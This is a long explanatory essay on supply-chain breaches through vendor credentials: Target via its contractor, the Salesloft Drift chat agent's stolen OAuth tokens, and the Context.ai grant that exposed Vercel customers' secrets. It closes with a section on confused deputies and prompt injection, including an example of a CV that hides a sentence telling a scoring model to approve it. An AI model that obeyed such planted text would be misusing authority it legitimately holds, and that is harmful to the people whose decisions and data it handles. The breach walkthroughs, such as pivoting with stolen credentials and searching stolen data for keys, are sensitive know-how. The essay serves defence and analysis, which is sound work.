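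Drawing a boundary around the audited systems has another drawback. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, Troy Leach, the council's chief technology officer, explained that attackers often target systems outside the boundary, which have less oversight and fewer controls, and try to reach the card data from there. A portal where a refrigeration firm submits invoices is the kind of system a retailer would want to leave out of a payment card audit.

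### What the standard requires now

The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), still strongly recommends segmentation without requiring it, and treats a flat network as entirely in scope. It changes how much a company has to prove before it can leave a system out of scope.

A system is now out of scope only if it could not affect the security of card data even after an attacker had taken it over. Under the older wording, an auditor might ask only whether a vendor portal was connected to the card systems, but now the auditor has to assume that an intruder controls the portal and ask where he could go next. Any machine with unrestricted connections to the card systems counts as part of the cardholder data environment, even if it never handles a card number. Servers that check logins are also in scope, so a directory like Target's would be included if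 its accounts worked on the registers.

Companies that rely on segmentation must also test it at least once a year and after any change to the barriers. The test must cover every barrier in use and confirm that the card systems are isolated from all out-of-scope systems. The tester can be an employee but must be organisationally independent. Service providers, which often hold card data for many merchants, must test every six months.

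The rules on vendors' remote access have changed less. A company must enable a vendor's account only when the vendor needs it, disable it otherwise and watch for unexpected activity. Version 2.0 already had nearly the same rule. Limiting when an account is open suits a technician who logs in twice a year for repairs better than a contractor who sends bills every week, whose account would have to be open much of the time. Monitoring would be more useful in the contractor's case, because it would be very unusual for an invoicing account to start probing other servers.

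The standard also requires multi-factor authentication for remote access that could lead to card data. But if a vendor connects to a part of the network that is properly separated from the card systems, the standard only recommends a second factor.

### Litan's argument

That exception resembles an argument that Litan, the Gartner analyst, made in Target's defence in February 2014. Litan told KrebsOnSecurity that not every vendor needed a two-factor login if Target believed its network was segmented. A week earlier, Litan had told the site that the standard did not require separate networks but did require two-factor logins for all outside parties with remote access.

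The two statements are compatible if Target treated the vendor systems as out of scope and therefore not subject to the rule. Version 2.0 did not make clear whether such systems were in scope. It required two-factor authentication for "network-level access" from outside by employees, administrators and third parties. A virtual private network gives that kind of access, but a login to a billing website arguably doesn't, so Target's position under the rule depended partly on which one Fazio used. Accounts differ on that. The current version removes the ambiguity by including web-based access.

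Litan's defence makes economic sense. Target had many suppliers, and issuing a token to each costs money and causes trouble when people lose their tokens. If a stolen vendor password opens only a billing page, the worst outcome is a few fraudulent invoices, which the company may reasonably accept.

But the defence relies heavily on the belief that the vendor systems were separate. That belief would have justified both weaker logins for vendors and a lighter audit of the systems they used. If it was false, those systems lacked both protections, and the auditors who might have found the mistake would have been checking other systems.

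Litan also thought that even if Target had separated the two sides, an intruder who "somehow escalated their Active Directory privileges" (obtained a more powerful account in Target's central directory) might have crossed between them.

### Counting what an intruder can reach

A small example shows how much difference this makes. A company has one vendor portal, eight servers and twenty registers, and an intruder has just taken control of the portal. Passwords are weak, as they were at Target, so he can get into any server he can connect to. Every register has an old remote-control program with a default password, so anyone who can connect to a register can take full control of it.

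**(a) With no barriers,** the portal can connect to everything. The intruder enters the eight servers with weak passwords and the twenty registers through the remote-control program, reaching all 28 machines.

**(b) A firewall in front of the registers.** Administrators have to maintain the registers, so the company can't block all traffic to them. The firewall lets one of the eight servers, the maintenance server, connect to each register's administration service, and blocks everything else. That service requires the password of an account that exists only on the registers. The intruder still enters all eight servers, including the maintenance server, but he can't enter the registers because the firewall blocks the remote-control program and he has no password for the administration service.

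**(c) The same firewall, with a shared administrator account.** To save trouble, the administrators use one account for both servers and registers, and a copy of its password is on one of the servers. The intruder enters the eight servers as before and finds the password. From the maintenance server, he uses the connection the firewall permits to log in to every register as an administrator, so he reaches all 28 machines.

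| Case | Servers reached | Registers reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No barriers | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| (b) Firewall before the registers | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (c) Firewall and shared administrator account | 8 | 20 | 28 |

The firewall in (c) works as designed, but it only adds one step for the intruder and doesn't keep them out. Separate zones therefore need separate credentials. The account that controls the registers should work nowhere else, and nobody should store its password on a machine in the other zone.

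A central directory makes (c) more likely, because it is designed to let one account work on many machines, whichever side of a firewall they are on. A company can avoid this by giving the registers their own directory, but it then has to maintain a second set of accounts, and administrators may be tempted to use the same password in both.

Segmentation tests can miss the difference between (b) and (c). The council's current guidance suggests port scanning, which means trying to connect to each machine from the other side of the barrier and recording what responds. In this example, a scan gives the same results in both cases because only the maintenance server gets through. A tester also has to look for credentials, as Verizon's consultants did.

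Even (b) is less safe than it appears from the count. An intruder who controls the maintenance server can wait until an administrator logs in to a register from it, then record the password. The current card standard addresses this by requiring, since 31 March 2025, multi-factor authentication for people who connect to the cardholder data environment over a network, including from inside the company. Someone who used a second factor to enter the company's network from outside has to do so again. Accounts that programs use for automated tasks are exempt, so an intruder can still connect through one of them with a single stolen secret.

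Case (b) also leaves the eight servers open. If one of them holds a customer database, the intruder can take it, much as Target's intruders took customers' contact details as well as card numbers. To protect the database, the company needs another barrier nearer the portal. For example, it could let the portal connect only to the server that stores invoices. This would reduce the number of servers the intruder can reach from eight to one, but only if the company also stops the invoice server from connecting to the other seven.

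### The 2017 settlement

In May 2017, Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to settle with the attorneys general of 47 states and the District of Columbia. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Becerra* (2017) called the amount a record. California received the largest share, more than $1.4 million.

The conditions are in the Attorneys General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, and three of its paragraphs deal directly with vendors, network barriers and accounts.

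Paragraph 12 required Target to write and maintain procedures for auditing whether its vendors complied with its security programme. The former vendor manager who spoke to Krebs doubted that Target had ever done even a basic security assessment of a firm like Fazio. Auditors might have noticed that Fazio relied on a free malware scanner. But auditing a vendor only makes login theft less likely; it doesn't limit what a thief can do with a stolen login.

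Paragraph 17 required Target to keep its cardholder data environment segmented from the rest of its network, map the connections between the two, and run a programme of penetration tests. The card industry's standard only recommended segmentation, so under the standard alone Target could have kept a flat network and accepted a bigger audit.

Paragraph 18 required Target to control access to employee accounts, vendor accounts and service accounts, which programs use, with strong, regularly changed passwords. Target also had to restrict or disable unnecessary network programs that gave access to card systems, such as the forgotten remote-control program in the example, and take "a reasonable and risk-based approach" to adding two-factor authentication to individual, administrator and vendor accounts. Under that wording, Target could still decide that a supplier's invoicing login did not need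 a second factor, which was its position before the breach.

The settlement would have ruled out case (a) but did less about (c). These paragraphs didn't explicitly require separate administrator accounts for the card systems. Two-factor logins for administrators would have made a shared password less useful to a thief, if the machines demanded the second factor for every kind of login. Paragraph 20 also required Target to detect or block unauthorised programs on its registers. An intruder with administrator powers might be able to change the list of authorised programs, but would have to do so before his malware could run.

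The segmentation rule also protected only the card systems. Target had no specific duty to separate the customer database from which the thieves took contact details, although the penetration tests had to cover its whole network. The duties to map and segment the network, and everything in paragraph 18, expired after five years, but the vendor audits and penetration tests had no such limit.

The payment to the states was a small part of what the breach cost. Target (2014) expected $148 million in breach expenses for the second quarter of 2014 alone, eight times the later settlement, and expected insurance to cover $38 million of that. The expenses included money set aside for what Target believed were the vast majority of claims against it, including those from the card networks. In February 2014, Litan had estimated the losses at up to $420 million, counting replacement cards, fines, legal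 fees and credit monitoring for customers. That estimate left out new equipment for reading chip cards, which Target's finance chief thought could cost another $100 million.

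## Salesloft Drift, 2025: a chat agent's stolen tokens

In 2025, thieves broke into Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft had acquired the year before, held working credentials for hundreds of companies, whereas Fazio Mechanical Services had a login to one large retailer.

The thieves copied the OAuth tokens that Drift used to access its customers' other services, then used them with their own software. They did not manipulate the AI model behind Drift with a planted message, and the model took no action that it shouldn't have. Of the recent cases involving AI agents, this is the closest parallel to the theft of Fazio's login. The main difference is that a stolen Drift token gave direct access to the valuable data, while Target's intruders still had to get from a supplier's entry point to the registers.

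### Why Drift held the tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions, pick out likely buyers and book meetings with salespeople. Salesloft's product page, *Chat Agent*, calls it an "always-on seller". To be useful, the results have to reach the sales team's records, which many customers kept in Salesforce, an online service for managing customer relationships.

A Drift customer guide, *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My*, describes the connection as a two-way sync. Drift sends Salesforce the details of potential customers, chat records and any meetings booked. On some plans, Salesforce also sends lists of accounts to Drift. The sync runs day and night with no employee there to type a password, so the customer approves the connection once and Drift keeps the tokens.

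Customers could connect Drift to many other services in the same way. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the thieves also took tokens for services including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI.

### From a code repository to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. According to Salesloft's summary of Mandiant's findings, quoted in Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. GitHub is a service where companies store program code and run automated jobs, called workflows, that test and publish it. The intruders downloaded code, added a guest user and set up their own workflows. During the same months they looked around the Salesloft and Drift applications. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services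 (AWS), a cloud platform, and took the customers' tokens.

As with Target, the public record leaves out part of the intruders' route. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into GitHub, or how they got into Drift's cloud environment and obtained the tokens. Companies sometimes leave cloud credentials in their code or give them to the workflows that publish it. The intruders could have used either to get from GitHub into the cloud environment, but nobody has confirmed this.

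The thieves used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Austin Larsen told The Record (*Salesloft*) that Google knew of at least 700 victims. "Potentially affected" might be more accurate than "victims", since CyberScoop's figure of more than 700 targeted companies includes at least one that lost nothing. Nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the attack involved them, and more than 20 of those sold cybersecurity products.

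Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed log of what the thieves did in its Salesforce account. They logged in on the evening of 12 August and listed the kinds of record it contained. Over the next two days they looked up how Cloudflare's support cases were structured, counted its accounts, contacts and users, and checked Salesforce's limits on how much data a program could fetch. On 16 August they came back to count the cases. The next day, from a different network address, they ran a bulk export that copied the text of support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

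Cloudflare interpreted this as hours of careful study. David Bradbury, chief security officer of the login-software company Okta, thought the attempts on his company came from one script that hit every customer. Cloudflare's log fits either explanation, because the commands on 14 August came in bursts of twenty seconds or less, several hours apart. The exports were fast enough to automate. Running 700 exports one after another at the speed of Cloudflare's would take about 39 hours.

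On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens for every customer at once. This was much easier than removing malware from Target's registers, but the known exports had ended two days earlier. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security, gave no indication that the tokens had already been stolen. Cloudflare did not hear that the attack had affected it until 23 August, eleven days after the thieves first logged in.

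At first, Google believed that only the Salesforce connection was affected. On 28 August it told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Larsen and colleagues described actual misuse only in Salesforce accounts and a very small number of mailboxes.

### Credentials in support records

Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After each export, the thieves searched the data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Such searches are easy. For example, a plain text search for "AKIA" finds the identifiers of long-term AWS keys, which start with those letters.

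Support records contain credentials because customers paste in logs or keys that seem relevant when they ask for help. Cloudflare doesn't ask for secrets in support cases, but customers can type anything into the text fields. When it searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to control Cloudflare accounts. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious activity connected with them. It also told customers to replace any other credentials they had ever shared with its support team.

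Those 104 tokens had been issued to Cloudflare's customers, who may never have used Drift themselves. Their supplier's supplier had put their accounts at risk. Each export could give the thieves new credentials, some of which could open systems that had never been connected to Drift.

On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the thieves used a program that scans for secrets to test an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was no longer valid. Cloudflare couldn't tell where the thieves got it, but suggested it might have been in data stolen from another Drift customer.

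The Drift theft may have led to further break-ins. In November 2025, Salesforce warned of unusual activity through applications made by Gainsight, another company whose software connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. Gainsight had earlier confirmed that it was a victim of the Drift theft, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). An extortion group called ShinyHunters said it had used secrets stolen through Drift to break into Gainsight and then reached another 285 Salesforce accounts, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach*. This is only the group's word, and Larsen had said in September that there was no compelling evidence linking ShinyHunters to the Drift theft. But such an attack would fit Google's August warning that the thieves might use stolen credentials to get into the systems of victims' clients and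 partners.

A company can reduce this risk by scanning support messages as they arrive and deleting any keys, instead of searching for them after a theft.

### The separation between Salesloft and Drift

Salesloft also asked Mandiant to find out whether the intruders had compromised its main sales product and to "verify the segmentation between the Drift and Salesloft environments", according to a Salesloft advisory quoted by Cyber Daily. Salesloft later reported that Mandiant had verified the segmentation and found evidence of only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft application. Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*.

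If the finding is right, segmentation may have kept the breach from spreading to a second product. But the evidence is thin. Salesloft published a short summary of Mandiant's conclusions after it had isolated Drift's systems and taken them offline. It is unclear from the summary whether Mandiant was describing the barriers as they stood in March or after this work. The intruders also seem to have moved from Salesloft's GitHub account to Drift's cloud environment, so the separation may not have extended to the company's code repositories.

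A barrier between the two products could do little to protect Drift's customers, because the attackers had entered the product that held the tokens.

### Why some customers lost less

The same thieves used the same kind of token against hundreds of companies within days, so differences in the outcome are some evidence of which controls worked.

Okta reported in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce account. The token was valid, but Okta had given Salesforce a list of the network addresses from which to accept connections, and the attempt failed because it came from an address that wasn't on the list.

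This control protects a public online service roughly as a firewall protects a company's internal network, because a thief needs a permitted address as well as a token. It suits programs better than people, because a supplier's servers usually connect from a fairly fixed set of addresses. Drift had published its addresses before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), and Salesforce let customers restrict connected applications by address, so other Drift customers could have set the same restriction as Okta.

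Many didn't because it is a lot of work. Bradbury told CyberScoop that it can take days or weeks of testing and investigation, with help from every vendor involved. A mistake in the list would also cut off a connection that the sales team relies on, and many online services don't offer the feature.

Okta sells security products, so it has a reason to advertise its success, but other evidence supports its account. Zscaler, another security company, had not restricted which IP addresses could use its Drift token, and it lost customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Salesforce's first alert to Zscaler was about unauthorised IP addresses using the token, and Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, named IP address limits as one of the lessons. Okta says the same control protected it again in the Gainsight attack.

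Address restrictions would have been much weaker if the thieves had sent their requests from inside Drift's cloud environment, which they had already entered. Those requests might well have come from addresses on Okta's list. The restrictions would still have made the theft riskier, since the thieves would have had to run the whole campaign on systems that Salesloft could watch. Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that received it, so that the program must prove it holds a secret key to use the token. A copied token is useless without that key, but a thief who controls the vendor's systems may be able to steal or use the key too.

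The narrow permissions of Drift's email connection limited the damage. On 9 August, the thieves used tokens from this connection to read mail in Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for companies. Larsen and colleagues wrote that the thieves could have opened only the mailboxes specifically connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was untouched and that the theft had exposed one email account. One mailbox can still contain passwords and contracts, but a token covering all of the company's mail would have exposed far more.

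The Salesforce tokens gave broader access. *Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025), by the security company SlashID, has a table of the permissions Drift requested, which include reading, creating and editing support cases and viewing all of them. SlashID doesn't give a source for the table, but Cloudflare's token could export case text in bulk, as its log confirms. Drift's guide to the Salesforce connection mentions potential customers, chats, meetings and accounts, but not support cases.

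A company that only wanted Drift to find buyers could therefore probably have withheld access to support cases. One that also wanted the chat agent to open cases for visitors would have needed to let it create cases, but not read all the old ones. The thieves would still have got names and phone numbers from sales records, but not the support text where customers had pasted their keys. Least privilege would have helped more here than at Target, where the contractor's account seems to have been narrow already.

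Customers had some reason to grant broad permissions. Drift's guide lists badly set permissions as one of the most common causes of trouble with the Salesforce connection, and an administrator may grant more access to stop the errors. SlashID says applications often end up with too much access because the available scopes are too coarse. After the breach, Cloudflare recommended that companies make sure vendors' applications don't run under administrator accounts.

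Zscaler's failure was simpler, in that it left its token active after it stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, so a thief could still use it. It planned to retire the token by the end of August, once it was sure that nothing still depended on it. Zscaler revoked the token as soon as Salesforce raised the alarm, but the thefts had ended a week earlier. The payment card industry's rule that companies should disable vendors' accounts when they aren't needed would have covered this token if the rule applied to sales records.

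Better monitoring might have caught the exports, because the thieves didn't behave like a chat agent. SlashID says a normal connection fetches dozens or hundreds of records at a time, and suggests looking for requests that return more than 10,000. The security instructor Joshua Wright, quoted by Krebs on Security, said attacks with legitimate tokens often go unnoticed because the attacker stays within the real user's access. At Cloudflare, the main export was over in three minutes, so an alert might not have helped much unless it automatically cut off the connection. But the reconnaissance had started more than four days earlier and included at least one unusually broad query.

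### One vendor with many customers' tokens

These customers could lose data even if their own networks were segmented, because the records were in an outside company's online service and a second outside company held the tokens for access to them. Cloudflare found no compromise of its own infrastructure, and Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) found that the incident was confined to its customer-records system.

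This arrangement makes the vendor a much better target than any one of its customers. A customer reviewing its connection to Drift sees one chat agent with access to some sales data, but a thief who breaks into Drift gets the access that all the customers have granted. No customer can measure that total or do much to reduce it, and each depends on how well the vendor protects its code and cloud accounts.

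Security questionnaires are a weak safeguard against this. Curry said that Drift had passed Zscaler's questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. An intruder in a code repository is hard to discover this way, especially if the vendor doesn't know about the intrusion.

A similar theft happened in June 2026 at Klue, which sells market intelligence to sales teams. Millward (2026) reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that the attackers got in with an old credential, obtained customers' OAuth tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce and other services. According to Huntress, a security company among the victims, Klue had created the credential to test a connection it later abandoned, but never disabled the credential. Tanium, another security company affected, had also lost data through Drift ten months earlier.

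## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: one employee's grant to an AI tool

An employee of Vercel, a web hosting platform, used a work account to sign up for a product from Context.ai, a company that makes AI agents. Vercel itself had not decided to connect to Context.ai, unlike the victims of the Drift theft, which had each chosen to connect the chat agent to their sales records. In spring 2026 an intruder used a token stolen from Context.ai to get into the employee's accounts, and from there reached keys and passwords belonging to Vercel's customers.

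Vercel (2026) described the intruder's route in a bulletin published on 19 April and last updated on 16 October, when Vercel closed the incident. The intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, then entered "a Vercel environment" and decrypted customers' environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a hosting platform passes to a program when building or running it, and they often include a database password or a key for a paid service. The bulletin lists no new findings after 23 April, and Vercel has never fully explained how the intruder got from one step to the next.

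### An employee's consent

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025 as a self-service product, according to its *Security Update* (2026). The suite's agents helped users build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and one feature let the agents act in users' other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a Vercel account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai said Vercel's settings appeared to have allowed the grant.

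Context.ai did not list the scopes behind "Allow All", so the exact breadth of the grant isn't public. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security had found a grant in Context.ai's Chrome extension to read a user's Google Drive files. But that grant had a different identifier from the application that Vercel told other companies to look for, so it doesn't establish what the stolen token covered. Context.ai also had a reason to stress Vercel's settings. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* notes that each company put some of the blame on the other.

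Target had chosen to give Fazio a login, and someone there could have refused it or asked about Fazio's security first. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, and The Hacker News (2026) could not establish whether Vercel had approved the tool. One employee's consent was enough to give an outside company lasting access to a Vercel account, without anyone at Vercel having to work out what the tool should be able to do. The token also carried some of the employee's own permissions, whereas Fazio had an account made for a supplier.

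If administrators had been required to approve new applications, which Google Workspace allows, someone would have had to consider that question. Harshawat explains in *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*, a help page for administrators, that employees can by default grant any outside application access to their account data. An administrator can instead block all applications that the company hasn't reviewed, or allow only those that ask for basic sign-in details. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes the opposite default, in which unreviewed applications are blocked until an administrator allows them. Whichever page is right about the default, the employee's grant went through.

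Microsoft has been taking this decision away from employees at companies that use its standard settings. In June 2025 it announced that these employees could no longer let outside applications read files and sites without an administrator's approval (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites*, 2025). It extended the rule to email and chat that autumn (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*). The following summer it tightened the rule for email but left existing consents in place (Microsoft, 2026). A company that changes its settings therefore still has to find and revoke its employees' old grants.

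Reviewing grants is also a lot of work. Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking them, counts an average of 88 per employee among the organisations it sees, including 31 with access to data. At a company of 1,000 people, that would mean reviewing 31,000 data-access grants. Microsoft's rule reduces the number by covering only certain kinds of content. An administrator might still have approved Context.ai, just as hundreds of companies had presumably approved Drift, but would have had a chance to notice how much access the tool would get.

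### The theft at Context.ai

In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS cloud environment. It blocked the intruder's access, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and its consumer product. It concluded only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

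Shutting down the servers did not invalidate the tokens the intruder had already copied. Revoking every user's token would have invalidated them, and Salesloft and Salesforce did this for Drift's Salesforce customers. Context.ai has not said whether it revoked any tokens in March. Revocation then might have come too late, since neither Context.ai nor Vercel has said when the intruder first used the Vercel employee's token. Vercel got no warning in March. It would not have been on Context.ai's list of affected customers, because the account belonged to an employee who had signed up alone.

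The intrusion at Context.ai may have started with malware on an employee's computer. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* describes an infection with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords and other login data. The employee had been searching for and downloading Roblox game cheats, which often carry such malware. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February. The thieves got logins for Google Workspace and three services for software developers.

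Hudson Rock called the infection's link to the breach "highly probable", mainly because its database showed no other infection of this kind at Context.ai. That evidence is circumstantial, and Hudson Rock sells warnings about such infections. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) nevertheless lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, although Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware.

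The logins Hudson Rock listed did not include one for AWS, so even if the theory is right, it is missing a step. Context.ai was a Vercel customer, and the infected computer's browser history showed visits to the page for managing Context.ai's environment variables. An AWS key stored there would supply the missing step, but nobody has reported finding one.

### From the Google account to customers' secrets

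According to Vercel, the intruder used the access gained through Context.ai to "take over" the employee's Google account. A token normally allows less than the owner's password does, so the intruder may have had very broad permissions, or may have used the token to find something that gave more access.

The intruder then got into the employee's Vercel account. Trend Micro suggested that the intruder could have used the company's single sign-on (one login that opens many systems), passwords found in email or documents, or another connected tool. Vercel's login process makes the first two plausible. According to Vercel's announcement of two-factor login, users can ordinarily sign in with a one-time code sent by email, and they turn on the second factor themselves. If a team uses single sign-on, Vercel relies on the outside login system and doesn't ask for another factor. Someone who could read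 the employee's email might have been able to collect a code, and someone already signed in as the employee might have needed nothing more.

A narrower scope would have helped with only some of these routes. With a token limited to documents, the intruder could not have collected emailed codes but could still have searched the documents for passwords. A separate login for Vercel's own systems would have helped with more of the routes. If Vercel had required a second factor that did not depend on the Google account, such as a code from an app on the employee's phone, control of that account would not have been enough to log in. Vercel put multi-factor authentication first in its advice to customers, but did not say whether the employee's account had it.

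Less is known about the last step, in which the intruder got from the employee's account to customers' variables. Vercel declined to answer CyberScoop's questions and did not say which internal systems the intruder had entered. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that the attacker "got further access" by listing variables not marked as sensitive, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. If he meant that some of those variables held credentials for other systems, the intruder used them to go beyond what the first login allowed, much as an attacker does after finding a domain administrator's password on a server.

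Under least privilege, an employee's account should be able to decrypt customers' settings only if the job requires it. But Vercel has not said what this employee's job was, or whether the intruders were still relying on the employee's permissions by then. Rauch strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, because the intruders moved so fast and knew Vercel's systems so well. Trend Micro pointed out that ordinary scripts could account for some of that speed.

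### What Vercel confirmed and what a seller claimed

Vercel confirmed that the intruder had compromised the variables of a "limited subset" of customers, and by 22 April it had found a few more compromised accounts. It never gave a total. Vercel also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies to check the code packages it publishes for other developers, and found no tampering. Altered packages could have harmed many more people than Vercel's customers.

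Meanwhile, someone using the ShinyHunters name offered to sell much more data for $2 million, claiming to have about 580 employee records, source code, internal messages and tokens for publishing code. None of this has been verified. ShinyHunters denied involvement, and Austin Larsen, the Google analyst who had tracked the Drift theft, thought the seller was probably an imposter trying to look more important.

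Even the confirmed loss could spread to other systems. Trend Micro estimated that a project on Vercel commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, which may include keys for databases, payments and email. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project would not protect them, because the stolen keys would still work elsewhere. One customer said OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach, about a leaked key that he had stored only on Vercel. This is a single report, and nobody has shown how the key leaked.

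Vercel also found a small number of compromised customer accounts that appeared to be unrelated to the April breach. Rauch described malware that searches people's computers for Vercel keys. He said in remarks quoted by SC Media that Vercel's logs show attackers who have a key quickly listing the variables that customers haven't marked as sensitive.

### The variables marked sensitive

Rauch said that Vercel encrypted all environment variables in storage. (Trend Micro wrongly cites him for the claim that ordinary ones were not encrypted.) Encryption in storage protects data if someone steals a disk, but it does little against an intruder using an authorised account, because the system decrypts the value for anyone with permission to see it.

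Customers could read an ordinary variable again after saving it, but not one marked "sensitive". When the feature launched, Vercel promised in *Sensitive environment variables are now available* that sensitive values could be decrypted "only" during builds, when the platform prepares a program to run. A customer who forgot a sensitive value had to enter a new one. An intruder using the customer's login, or an employee's, was also supposed to be unable to read it.

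Marking variables as sensitive seems to have kept the intruder from reading them. In April Vercel said it had no evidence that any sensitive values had been read. That sentence is no longer in the bulletin, which still describes only non-sensitive variables as compromised. Vercel reviewed logs of when variables were read, so its finding is stronger evidence than a lack of complaints. But a program can still read the sensitive variables it uses. An intruder able to publish a new version of a customer's program could make it send those values out, and a log of people viewing variables might not show that. Vercel advised customers to look for unexpected deployments (newly published versions).

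Customers had to turn the marking on, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access by default. A developer who saved a database password as an ordinary variable would see the program work normally and have no reason to check the setting. A team policy could require the marking for new variables on live sites and their test versions, but someone had to enable that too.

In an update on 20 April, Vercel said it was making new variables sensitive by default. According to the release notes for its command-line tool, the new default applied to live sites and test versions, but developers could opt out, and variables for use on a developer's own machine stayed readable. In July, Healey (2026) announced in *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values* that Vercel would also hide sensitive values of 32 characters or more in build logs.

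Vercel later replaced the switch with a choice between two types. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, updated in August 2026, a "Config" value stays readable, while a "Secret" can be replaced but not read. Secrets can now be used on developers' machines too. Vercel retired the team policy that had forced the marking, because it also applied to harmless settings. Choosing a type makes a developer think about each variable, but a team can no longer use that policy to stop someone from saving a password as Config.

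Variables that a connected service creates automatically are harder to protect, because a customer can't just change them to Secret in the list. The customer has to disconnect the service, replace its credentials, reconnect it with the sensitive option on, and republish the affected projects.

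## Agents tricked into misusing access they legitimately hold

The thieves who broke into Target, Drift and Vercel used stolen credentials. An outsider can also do harm by misleading an agent that already holds a credential. The agent then makes the request with a valid token and from its usual network address, so a list of permitted addresses like Okta's would not block the request. Nothing in the public record of the Target breach closely resembles this.

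### Hardy's compiler

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. Hardy (1988) explained the idea in *The Confused Deputy* with a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, and each customer could name a file where it would save debugging notes. The compiler also saved statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

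Hardy could not find a line of code that was at fault. The compiler's note-writing code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the company added the licence. Refusing every file name in the system directory would have blocked people with a good reason to write there. A list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

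Least privilege would have helped, because a licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing records. But the compiler needed permission to write the statistics file, so a customer could still have ruined that file by naming it. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler held two kinds of authority, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request.

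He preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply another for the debugging notes. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. The remedy relies on the compiler's code always using the right capability for each job, which ordinary code can do.

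### Why a language model is easy to confuse

Prompt injection turns an AI agent into a confused deputy by placing instructions in text the agent reads, which reaches the model in the same stream as its legitimate instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

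The older attack in the title, SQL injection, also passes off data as instructions. Someone types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so it never treats the text as a command. David C explains that a language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

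Developers can label outside text as data and train models to give the developers' instructions priority. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but whether a model follows a planted sentence still depends on its learned behaviour. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there may never be a complete fix. He also warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, because attackers can reword those phrases endlessly.

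An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarising a bug report may also find that the bug depends on a second one and sensibly read that report too. Whether such a change of plan is acceptable depends on how far the change departs from the user's request and who wrote the text that prompted it, but agents often have poor information about who wrote what.

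### A support message and a database key

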